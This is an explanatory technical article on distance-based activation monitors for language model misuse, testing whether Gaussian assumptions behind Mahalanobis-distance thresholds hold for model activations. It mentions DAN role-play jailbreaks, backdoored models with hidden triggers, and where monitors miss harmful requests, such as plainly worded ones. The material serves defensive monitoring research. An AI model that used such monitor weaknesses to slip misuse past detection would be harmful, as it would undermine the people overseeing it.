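# How reliable are Gaussian assumptions when language model activations are monitored for misuse?

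## What does a distance-based activation monitor compute, and where does it assume a Gaussian?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and computes its next word from the last of them. An activation monitor uses the intermediate numbers to estimate whether a prompt is an attempt at misuse, such as a request for help breaking into a computer network. Designers of distance-based monitors record the numbers that ordinary prompts produce, summarise them by a mean and a covariance, and set the monitor to raise an alarm when a new prompt's numbers are too far from the mean. A mean and a covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions), but data with the same mean and covariance can also have a very different distribution. Whether that harms the monitor depends on how its designer uses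 the distance.

Developers monitor language models because people misuse them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. They add that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training techniques too fragile to rely on alone. A second language model could read every exchange, but if it is as capable as the first, it may double the cost of the service.

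### Activations, and the probes that use them

A transformer, the network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Each layer adds an update to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, or hidden state. Its dimension d is often between 2,000 and 8,000; in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it is 4,096. A 500-token prompt therefore produces 500 activations at each layer, and the designer of a monitor has to choose among them or pool them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by cross-validation, and compared several ways of pooling over tokens. Other monitors use only the activation at the prompt's last token.

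The model already computes its activations, so a monitor that reuses them adds almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that such monitors use about a million times less compute than monitors that are themselves language models.

The main alternative to distance is the probe, a small classifier that developers train on labelled activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline approach. Anthropic's linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) have the same form. They multiply the activation x by a weight vector w, add a constant b, and squash the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels, which requires no assumption about how activations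 are distributed. Google has put probes into production against cyber misuse of Gemini, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists activation classifiers for sensitive domains among the safeguards on two of its models, Sol and Terra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that probes also form the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, though that monitoring targets misbehaviour by the models themselves.

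The main appeal of a distance-based monitor is that, unlike a probe, it can work without examples of the misuse it should catch.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Let μ be the mean of the benign activations and Σ their covariance matrix. Σ has d rows and d columns; its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how each pair of coordinates varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation x from the mean is

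D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose two coordinates have mean zero, variances 4 and 0.25, and no covariance. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but D² is 2²/4 = 1 for the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. An offset of 2 is ordinary along the first coordinate, whose standard deviation is 2, but very unusual along the second, whose standard deviation is 0.5. Points with equal D² form an ellipse four times as long as it is wide.

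D² also depends on the covariance between coordinates. Suppose both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, so the data form a narrow band along the diagonal. The point (1, 1) lies along the band and has a D² of about 1.05, while (1, −1) lies across it and has a D² of 20. A version that uses only the variances gives 2 for both points.

We can rotate the axes so that the data's coordinates are uncorrelated. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th new axis and aᵢ is the offset of x along it, then D² = Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ. Each term averages exactly 1 over the benign data, so D² averages d. This holds for every distribution with an invertible covariance, Gaussian or not. Because each squared offset is divided by the variance along its axis, a small offset along an axis with very low variance can add more to D² than a large offset along another.

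### Three detector designs

A one-class detector is fitted to benign data alone and flags anything with a large D². Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built one from 200 clean examples and tested it on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measure how the hidden state at the last prompt token changes from each layer to the next. For each layer, they compute a distance from the variances alone, the simplification just described, because they argue that the most informative anomalies are in low-variance coordinates. This gives 28 to 48 layer scores, depending on the model, which they combine using a second Mahalanobis distance that accounts for correlations between layers.

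The detector flagged 92 to 100% of DAN prompts, a family of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that use role-play. It flagged 92% of harmful requests without this framing on the largest model, but only 27% on Llama-3-8B. Distance measures how unfamiliar a prompt is, and a plainly worded harmful request may not be unfamiliar. Kramár and colleagues describe the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where harmful prompts closely resemble legitimate questions from people defending their networks.

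The second design gives each of several classes its own mean and scores an input by its distance to the nearest one. It comes from image recognition. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed the mean of a trained image classifier's internal features for each class and pooled the deviations from those means into one shared covariance matrix. They treated an image far from every class mean as abnormal. For a language model, the classes might be kinds of benign request, such as coding, translation and medical advice.

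Lee and colleagues argued for the Gaussian assumption from the form of the softmax. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given x has exactly the softmax form that a neural classifier's output layer uses. They wrote that features trained under a softmax "might also follow" such Gaussians, but class probabilities can have the softmax form without the classes being Gaussian. For example, suppose two classes on the positive numbers have densities e⁻ˣ and 2e⁻²ˣ. The logarithm of their ratio is a straight line in x, so the class probabilities have the softmax form exactly, yet neither class is close to Gaussian. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also takes it as support for the assumption that nearest-mean classification matched the softmax in accuracy. That doesn't settle the matter, because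 nearest-mean classification succeeds whenever the right mean is the nearest, which can happen with many differently shaped distributions.

The third design, the two-class likelihood ratio, needs harmful examples as well. The designer fits one Gaussian to benign activations (B) and another to harmful ones (H), and asks how much more probable x is under the second:

log p_H(x)/p_B(x) = ½(D²_B − D²_H) + ½ log(|Σ_B|/|Σ_H|).

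Here D²_B and D²_H are the squared distances from the two class means, each computed with that class's own covariance, and |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance, which measures the volume a class occupies. *TrajGuard* (2026) detects jailbreaks by following the hidden states while the model writes its answer. It reduces the activations to their main directions of variation, then fits two Gaussians in this way.

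*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that when classes have separate covariances, comparing them requires the covariance determinants as well as the distances. As an extreme example, suppose both classes have mean zero in one dimension, with variance 1 for benign inputs and 100 for harmful ones. Every point except zero is then closer to the harmful class in Mahalanobis distance, so a rule that compared only distances would flag all of them. The determinant term accounts for the harmful class spreading its probability over a wider range, and moves the boundary out to about 2.2 benign standard deviations from zero.

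Now suppose the two classes share one covariance, Σ_B = Σ_H = Σ. The determinants are equal and their term vanishes. Multiply out the two squared distances:

D²_B = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_BᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_BᵀΣ⁻¹μ_B

D²_H = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_HᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_HᵀΣ⁻¹μ_H

The quadratic term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same in both, so it drops out of the difference and leaves

log p_H(x)/p_B(x) = wᵀx + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_H − μ_B) and b = ½(μ_BᵀΣ⁻¹μ_B − μ_HᵀΣ⁻¹μ_H).

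When the two classes share a covariance, this method is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). When each class has its own covariance, the quadratic term remains and the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). The LDA rule has the same form as a linear probe and differs only in how the weight vector w is obtained. LDA computes w from the two class means and the shared covariance, while a probe learns it from labels. A linear probe can therefore work well on activations that violate every Gaussian assumption, so its success is not evidence that those assumptions hold.

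The linear rule and the one-class detector can disagree sharply on the same input. Suppose the variances are still 4 and 0.25, the benign mean is (0, 0) and the harmful mean is (2, 1). Then w = (0.5, 4) and b = −2.5. The point (0, −2) has a benign D² of 16, so a one-class detector would probably flag it. The linear rule scores it −10.5, which is strongly benign, because it lies on the side away from the known harmful examples. The linear rule has missed an attack if the input is a new kind of misuse, but if it is an innocent prompt in a rare language, the one-class detector has raised a false alarm.

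### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a monitor's false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Since nearly all traffic is benign, small differences in the false alarm rate determine whether a monitor is usable. At a rate of 1%, a million benign prompts produce 10,000 false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% and measured average rates of 12.5 to 15.7% in their tests on backdoored models (models with a hidden trigger planted during training), which would mean 125,000 to 157,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. In Anthropic's system, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system in shadow mode, it flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 in a million.

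AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number, the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods but can make them look better than they are. If benign and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width with centres 2.33 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.95, but a monitor with its threshold set for 1% false alarms detects only half of the misuse. McKenzie and colleagues found this gap in practice. Their attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, yet on the test data their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes interactions at a 1% false alarm rate. The best language model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. More recent work tends to report the detection rate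 at a fixed false alarm rate from the start. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, when asked to assess its own conversations, flags 78% of those that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, at a 1% false alarm rate.

Many papers instead fix the detection rate at 95% and report the resulting false alarm rate. The false alarm rate is about 25% in the example with two equal bell curves.

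Comparing such numbers requires knowing which class each paper calls positive. In misuse detection it is usually the harmful class. Lee and colleagues call normal data positive, so their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of foreign images detected while 95% of normal images pass, or the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate in the terms used here. The meaning of "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" also depends on which class is positive. Suppose benign and harmful scores are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for benign scores and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for harmful ones. The rate is then 61% if harmful is positive (the share of benign inputs flagged when the monitor catches 95% of misuse) and 25% if benign is positive (the share of misuse missed when 95% of benign inputs pass).

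The Gaussian-based distance accounts for only part of the detection performance that Lee and colleagues report. They trained a network on photographs (CIFAR-10) and used pictures of house numbers (SVHN) as the foreign data. At a 5% false alarm rate, the distance on the final features alone detected 54.5% of the foreign images, compared with 32.5% for a simple baseline based on the classifier's confidence and 86.6% for the best earlier method. The distance outperformed that earlier method when the researchers either nudged each image slightly toward its nearest class (92.3%) or combined the scores of several layers (91.5%). Doing both raised detection to 96.4%. Neither addition depends on the features being Gaussian, and all of these results are for images.

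### Three uses of the Gaussian

A designer may use the Gaussian assumption to rank inputs, to take a threshold from a table, or to claim that no other rule could do better. These uses require the data to have very different properties.

Ranking inputs by D² depends least on the Gaussian assumption. For a single Gaussian, ordering inputs by increasing D² orders them from most to least probable, because D² is twice the negative log-likelihood minus a constant. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give this relation in *How is BERT surprised?*, where they fitted Gaussians to the hidden states of three older transformers to detect linguistic anomalies. The same order holds for any distribution whose density falls steadily as D² grows (called an elliptical distribution), however heavy its tails. A monitor may rank well even if the distribution is not elliptical, as long as harmful inputs have a larger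 D² than benign ones.

D² can still rank prompts wrongly. Suppose benign traffic forms two equal clusters on a line, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A point at 0, where almost no benign prompts fall, gets a D² of 0, the lowest possible score. The centre of each cluster, where the density is about 45 times higher, gets 0.9. The score misleads even though the mean and covariance are correct. Li and colleagues defend the Gaussian as the distribution that assumes least once the mean and covariance are fixed, which is a fair reason to start with it but does not prevent this error.

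Looking up an alarm threshold in a table requires a much stronger assumption, that x is exactly Gaussian. Subtracting the mean and rescaling by the covariance then turns x into d independent standard normal numbers. D² is the sum of their squares, so it follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. The designer can pick a false alarm rate and look up the matching threshold without further data. In two dimensions the threshold for a 1% rate is 9.2, so the point with D² of 16 would trigger an alarm and the point with D² of 1 would not. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) sets thresholds this way for game-playing agents, with a separate covariance for each action. It applies the chi-square distribution to the distance from the nearest class, although the distribution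 strictly holds for the distance from the class an input belongs to. The distance to the nearest class is never the larger of the two, so under the paper's assumptions the actual false alarm rate is at or below the chosen one.

The chi-squared law describes only benign inputs, so it requires no assumption about how harmful ones are distributed. But a threshold based on it is reliable only if the law is accurate in the upper tail of D² and the mean and covariance are the true values rather than estimates. In high dimension, even small errors in the variance can greatly change the false alarm rate. For d = 4,096, D² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, which puts the 1% threshold near 4,310, just 5% above the mean. If every variance in live traffic is 5% larger than in the fitted data, about half of all benign prompts exceed that threshold. Min and colleagues instead set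 their threshold from the scores of held-out clean examples, so their false alarm rate does not depend on the Gaussian assumption.

Claiming that a monitor is optimal requires the strongest assumptions, because optimality also depends on the distribution of harmful inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the highest detection rate for a given false alarm rate is a threshold on the likelihood ratio p_H(x)/p_B(x). If both classes are Gaussian, this gives the linear rule when their covariances are equal and the quadratic rule when they differ. In the second case, a linear rule detects fewer harmful inputs at the same false alarm rate.

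By the lemma, a one-class detector that thresholds D² is optimal only if the likelihood ratio rises with D², which depends on where harmful activations lie. When benign activations are Gaussian, the ratio rises with D² if harmful activations are spread evenly over the whole region or form a wider Gaussian with the same shape and mean. If they cluster to one side, as in the example with means at (0, 0) and (2, 1), the ratio does not rise consistently with D². Benign data alone does not show which case holds, so even a perfect Gaussian fit to ordinary prompts would not guarantee that the detector is optimal.

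## Do language model activations follow a Gaussian distribution?

Language model activations do not exactly follow a Gaussian distribution, and how far they depart from one depends on what is measured. Most single coordinates of a hidden state have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A few coordinates take values thousands of times larger than the rest, mostly at particular tokens. D² depends on the joint distribution of all the coordinates, and the evidence about that distribution comes from text embeddings and image features rather than from the hidden states that monitors use.

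### Tests on single numbers

The most negative result comes from research on quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. In *RDQ*, Singh (2026) ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at each of its 32 layers. The KS test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a sample and a bell curve, and gives p, the probability of a gap at least that large if the sample came from the bell curve. Singh counts a layer as non-Gaussian when p is at most 0.05, and reports 27 such layers (84%). But the paper also lists six layers that pass (1, 7, 20, 26, 28 and 30), which leaves 26 (81%). Most layers fail by either count. Layer 7 passes with p = 0.32, while layer 23 fails with p = 0.003 and its distribution has two peaks.

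Singh used 32 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut each one at 512 tokens. Models produce their most extreme values at the first token. Singh dropped the first eight tokens of every passage, so those values are unlikely to explain the failures.

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Expected Attention*. They describe the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B as single-peaked and approximately Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. Their evidence is histograms with the best-fitting bell curve drawn over them, for example at layers 16 and 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Histograms show the tails of a distribution much less clearly than the middle. If one value in 500 lay ten standard deviations from the mean, the bar would be too short to see, yet a Gaussian would practically never produce such a value.

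Devoto and colleagues' method also tests the Gaussian assumption indirectly. It uses the Gaussian to predict how strongly later tokens will attend to earlier ones, so that the model can discard stored tokens it won't need. On a 5,000-token text, the predictions correlated strongly with the attention Llama-3.1-8B computed. This supports the Gaussian as a working approximation for certain weighted sums of the coordinates, but it doesn't test the tails. The researchers also limit their claim to the states that enter a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. Earlier work they cite found that values inside those blocks look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

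Many monitors read the last token of the prompt. The closest study to that setting is *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B a few labelled examples followed by a text to classify, and recorded the hidden state at the last token, where the model was about to name the class. They kept 2,000 correctly classified texts per class and examined one coordinate at a time within each class. Across five datasets of news stories, encyclopedia entries, emotional messages and film reviews, the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and the distributions were almost perfectly symmetric. Results were similar for GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

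Haider and colleagues call a coordinate practically normal if its KS gap is below 0.1, whatever the p-value. Between 91% and nearly 100% of coordinates in the Llama model meet this standard, but the standard is generous. Compared with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, a uniform distribution has a KS gap of 0.057 and a Laplace distribution, with a kurtosis of 6, has a gap of 0.062, so both would count as practically normal. The standard also leaves the tails almost unconstrained, since a gap just under 0.1 would allow nearly 11% of values to lie beyond a point that only 1% of a Gaussian exceeds.

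### What goes into the sample

These findings are compatible because the researchers constructed their samples differently. Singh's procedure records one variance and runs one test for each layer, which suggests that it pools the values of all coordinates. A layer can fail a pooled test even if its vectors are Gaussian. For example, suppose a Gaussian vector has two independent coordinates, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Each coordinate has a kurtosis of 3, but a list that mixes the values of both has a kurtosis of 5.3. If the coordinates also have different means, the list can have two peaks, as at layer 23.

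The largest kurtosis figures have the same problem. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token and found values of about 140 in a small GPT-2 trained in the usual way. They explain this with a simplified model, x = αeᵢ + z, where z is a standard Gaussian vector and α is a large constant added to coordinate i. With α = 1,000 and d = 4,096, the kurtosis across coordinates is about 4,000. Yet x is exactly Gaussian, with a mean that is large in one coordinate, and D² subtracts the mean.

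Haider and colleagues found that the mean of a coordinate often differs between topics, such as sport and business. In GPT-2, the topics overlap in the early layers and start to separate around layers 5 and 6. In the Llama model, the separation was far from complete, as 28% of comparisons between pairs of news topics showed an overlap above 75%, and 18% showed an overlap below 25%. Activations from benign traffic on many topics therefore form a mixture of overlapping clusters, even if each cluster is close to Gaussian along every coordinate.

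Kurtosis can miss such a mixture. Separate clusters lower kurtosis, to 1.4 in the earlier example of two clusters centred at −3 and 3. Heavy tails raise it, so a distribution with both features can have a kurtosis near 3, the value for a Gaussian.

| Work | Model | Numbers in one sample | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Llama-3-8B | One layer, apparently with all coordinates pooled | KS test, p ≤ 0.05 | 26 of 32 layers fail |
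| Devoto and colleagues | Three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters | Hidden-state values at one layer | Histogram against a fitted curve | Roughly Gaussian, with a few outliers |
| Haider and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 | One coordinate, at the last token, within one class | KS gap below 0.1 | 91 to 100% of coordinates pass |
| Kaul and colleagues | GPT-2 with 130 million parameters | All coordinates of one token | Kurtosis | About 140 |

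### Why single coordinates look normal

Each coordinate of a hidden state is a sum of many independent contributions, and such sums tend toward a Gaussian distribution. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, work out how quickly this happens in a transformer. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a Gaussian. Suppose a layer forms a weighted sum of d independent inputs that have equal variance and the same excess kurtosis κ, with weights wᵢ whose squares add up to 1. The excess kurtosis of the sum is κ Σᵢ wᵢ⁴. If the weights are equal, this is κ/d, so with d = 4,096 an excess kurtosis of 100 shrinks to 0.024.

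Residual connections interrupt the averaging because they add each layer's output to the old coordinates. If the output is Gaussian, independent of the old coordinate and equal to it in variance, the sum keeps a quarter of the old coordinate's excess kurtosis. An excess kurtosis of 100 would fall only to 25, and it would fall less if the output had a smaller variance. Ji and colleagues' analysis thus explains both observations, since dense mixing makes most coordinates look normal while the residual stream preserves a few extreme ones. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is an idealisation.

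The same averaging applies to random projections, which are sums of the coordinates with random weights. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measured activations at 454 combinations of model and layer, using 10 million tokens for each. The collection includes language, vision, protein and genomic models. Most combinations had an excess kurtosis below about 0.3, and a Gaussian described random projections well in those cases.

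Averaging coordinates did not always produce a Gaussian distribution, however. At one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the excess kurtosis was 1.11. Simon and colleagues took 5,000 random projections of this layer and recorded the largest value of each over 100,000 samples. The median of these largest values was 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a Gaussian. If the coordinates were independent, kurtosis this mild would have left the projections nearly Gaussian. Either a few directions hold most of the variance, or some tokens deviate from the mean in nearly every direction at once.

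Image model features can also be non-Gaussian. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) projected image features onto 1,000 random directions and tested each projection for normality. For Inception, an image classifier with 2,048 features, the average p-value was below 0.005 on all four datasets and as low as 10⁻¹⁹¹ on one. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. Since p-values average about 0.5 when the data are Gaussian, the CLIP features probably aren't Gaussian either.

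Passing Gaussian tests on every single coordinate and projection would not validate a threshold on D², because small departures that all coordinates share add up in D². Suppose each prompt's deviation from the mean is a standard Gaussian vector in 4,096 dimensions, multiplied by a scale that all its coordinates share. Let the squared scale be 0.9 for half of the prompts and 1.1 for the other half. Every projection then has variance 1 and a kurtosis of 3.03, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and a KS test on one coordinate would need nearly four million prompts to detect the difference. But D² clusters around 3,686 and 4,506 instead of 4,096. Nearly every prompt in the upper cluster exceeds about 4,310, the threshold that would give a 1% false alarm rate under the Gaussian assumption, so the actual rate is 49%.

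Token activations in language models do vary somewhat in length. When Simon and colleagues rescaled every token to the same length, the ratio of the mean's length to the spread rose by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and 4.3 across those of ModernBERT-Large. Rescaling would have had little effect if all tokens had similar lengths. The extreme tokens described below may account for part of the increase, and neither figure comes from last prompt tokens alone.

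### Testing all coordinates together

Most tests for joint normality suit only a handful of dimensions. The Henze–Zirkler test, whose formula appears in *Testing error distribution by kernelized Stein discrepancy in multivariate time series models* (2020), computes a Mahalanobis distance between every pair of samples. This requires the inverse of the sample covariance, which exists only if there are more samples than dimensions. The test is still unreliable when the samples only slightly outnumber the dimensions. *QAEncoder* (2024), a paper on document retrieval, applied it to samples from a true 768-dimensional Gaussian and found that it tends to reject normality when there are too few samples.

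In the extreme case of exactly one more sample than dimensions, every sample lies at the same D² from the sample mean, whatever the distribution. For 769 samples in 768 dimensions, each D² is 767. The fitted covariance matches the sample so closely that the distances contain no information about the distribution's shape.

A very large sample creates the opposite problem, because the KS test then rejects even tiny departures from a Gaussian. For a sample of size n, the test at the 5% level rejects any gap larger than about 1.36/√n, which is 0.043 for 1,000 values and 0.0004 for 10 million. No real dataset is exactly Gaussian, so every layer fails with enough data. Interpreting a p-value therefore requires knowing the size of the departure.

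Researchers often fall back on testing one coordinate at a time. *Igeood* (2022) tested DenseNet, an image classifier, this way on the grounds that its many dimensions would be unfavourable for a joint test. Most layers looked Gaussian, but the last block sometimes did not. For the reasons above, such a result does not establish whether the joint distribution is Gaussian.

There is also some indirect evidence of joint structure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved real activations toward other points and measured the change in the model's output. The output changed more when the target was another real activation than when it was a random point. This is evidence against a Gaussian only if the random points had the same mean and covariance as real activations. Otherwise, the model might be responding to differences in mean or covariance.

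### The chi-square quantile plot

The most useful check for a monitor is to plot D² itself against the chi-square distribution it should follow if activations are Gaussian. The designer computes D² for a set of benign prompts, sorts the values, and plots each one against the chi-square value expected at its rank. With 1,000 prompts, for example, the designer plots the 990th smallest D² against the 99th percentile of the chi-square distribution.

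If the activations are Gaussian, the points lie along the diagonal. If the points bend upward at the right-hand end, the largest distances exceed their predicted values, and a textbook threshold will produce too many false alarms. If the points run above the diagonal throughout, the prompts vary more than the fitted covariance implies. A sudden step suggests separate groups of prompts, as in the example with two scales. These interpretations hold only if the designer fits the mean and covariance to different prompts from those plotted, because distances within the fitted sample are artificially regular.

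*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) plots 409,600 feature vectors that an image model produced from 1,600 photographs of faces. The vectors have only eight dimensions. Most points follow the diagonal expected of a Gaussian, but the tails are heavier. The paper concludes that a Gaussian describes the bulk of the distribution well, but a designer who wants a 1% false alarm rate would care more about the tails.

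Summarising the plot by a single number can be misleading. *Semantic Volume* (2025) reduced text embeddings (vectors that represent whole passages) to their main directions of variation and measured how well a straight line fits each plot. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, exceeded 0.8 for 90.5% of plots for queries and 71.4% for responses. The paper takes this as strong support for a Gaussian, but both axes of the plot are sorted, so the points always rise together. Even if D² followed an exponential distribution, which has a far heavier upper tail than Gaussian data would give, R² would still be about 0.82 in a high-dimensional plot.

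Even a perfect plot does not prove that the data are Gaussian. For example, a vector could lie on one of the d coordinate axes, chosen at random, point either way along it with equal probability, and have a squared length drawn from the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Its covariance would be the identity matrix and its D² would be exactly chi-square, although all but one of its coordinates would be zero. A good plot therefore supports using a chi-square table to set a threshold for false alarms, but not the claim that D² orders inputs from most to least probable.

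### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The best-documented departures from a Gaussian are in a few extreme coordinates. They come in two forms, with different consequences for a distance-based monitor.

Some coordinates have a large offset at almost every token. Simon and colleagues measure this by dividing the length of the mean vector by the length of the vector of standard deviations. At a representative layer, the ratio is below 1 for GPT-2 but about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports that in a standard language model of 290 million parameters, the largest average absolute value of any coordinate was 28 times the median.

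Such concentration in a few coordinates or directions is a kind of anisotropy, and it is compatible with a Gaussian. A Gaussian can have any mean and much more variance in some directions than in others. D² corrects for both if the mean and covariance are estimated accurately.

Massive activations are very large values that occur at only a few tokens, and they violate the Gaussian assumption when a monitor pools activations across tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and occur in three coordinates in each of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 at ordinary tokens but equals 1,000 at the first token of every 500-token prompt. Over all tokens, its standard deviation is about 45 and its kurtosis is about 500, and no single Gaussian describes both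 groups of tokens. If the monitor reads only ordinary tokens, the coordinate may still be Gaussian.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace these values through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks create them, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. A monitor on an early or final layer may therefore avoid them.

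Whether a token produces massive activations depends more on its position than on its meaning. When Sun and colleagues placed each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary at the start of a text, 99.8% produced massive activations. A first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same transformation to it in every prompt and moves it toward a particular direction. The output of the next feed-forward block grows roughly with the square of the token's component along that direction, which turns a moderate alignment into an extreme value. Delimiters such as full stops and newlines can produce massive activations in the same way, because they attend mostly to themselves in some attention heads.

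After this amplification, different first tokens and delimiters have nearly identical vectors. Pooled activations therefore contain a small, tight cluster far from the rest.

### What produces the extreme values

The optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training, is one cause of high kurtosis across coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues trained similar models with different optimisers, kurtosis was about 140 with Adam, the common choice, about 70 with RMSProp, and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam and RMSProp scale the update of each weight separately, which can favour particular coordinates. When they rotated the gradients before applying Adam and changed attention so that a head could attend to nothing, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 without loss of performance.

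Training also determines how large the values become. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. The peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so cutting the decay to a quarter roughly doubles the peak. The affected coordinates depend on chance, as three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed shared none of their top three coordinates. Within one run, the final top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. In a smaller model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

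Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one setting at a time, and showed that architecture matters strongly. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
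| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for attention queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 153 |

Most of these models predict text about as well as the standard one. Gating, which lets a model scale down attention's output depending on the input, nearly eliminated the extreme values too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found a smaller effect in small pilot models, where a gate reduced the largest hidden value by 52%. A different change, replacing the plain running sum over layers, reduced it by 60%.

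Ji and colleagues removed the residual connections. With suitable initialisation and a different optimiser, their 24-layer models kept excess kurtosis close to zero throughout training. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was slightly lower, at 43.5% compared with 44.9% for a standard model.

Researchers disagree about whether models need these extreme values. Vemula tested the idea that the values arise because the residual stream serves as both working memory and the final answer. Vemula's models have a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the outlier still formed inside that channel. At 290 million parameters, the outlier was a quarter as large as in a standard model but more concentrated on the first token.

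Vemula concludes that the outlier has a function. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' experiments if the function requires a distinctive first token but not a very large value. One of their models with small activations still used the first token as a fixed reference point for attention. For monitoring, the outlier's size matters more than its function, and size varies so much with the training recipe that a normality test on one model is weak evidence about another. Even a retrained copy of the same model may have its outliers in different coordinates.

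### The last prompt token

None of these studies tests whether the whole activation vector at the last prompt token is Gaussian. Haider and colleagues examined activations at the last token, but they tested one coordinate at a time, within one class, on short classification tasks that the model got right. A monitor's benign traffic also contains long conversations, code, text in many languages, and requests the model handles badly.

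Reading activations only at the last token could help or hurt the Gaussian assumption. A chat system usually closes the prompt with the same few formatting tokens, so the monitor always reads the same token in the same role, which removes much of the variation that comes from pooling different words. But in some formats the last token is a newline, and newlines are among the tokens that can have massive activations. A massive activation in every prompt would shift the mean by a large but harmless amount, whereas one that appeared in only some prompts would split benign prompts into two distant groups.

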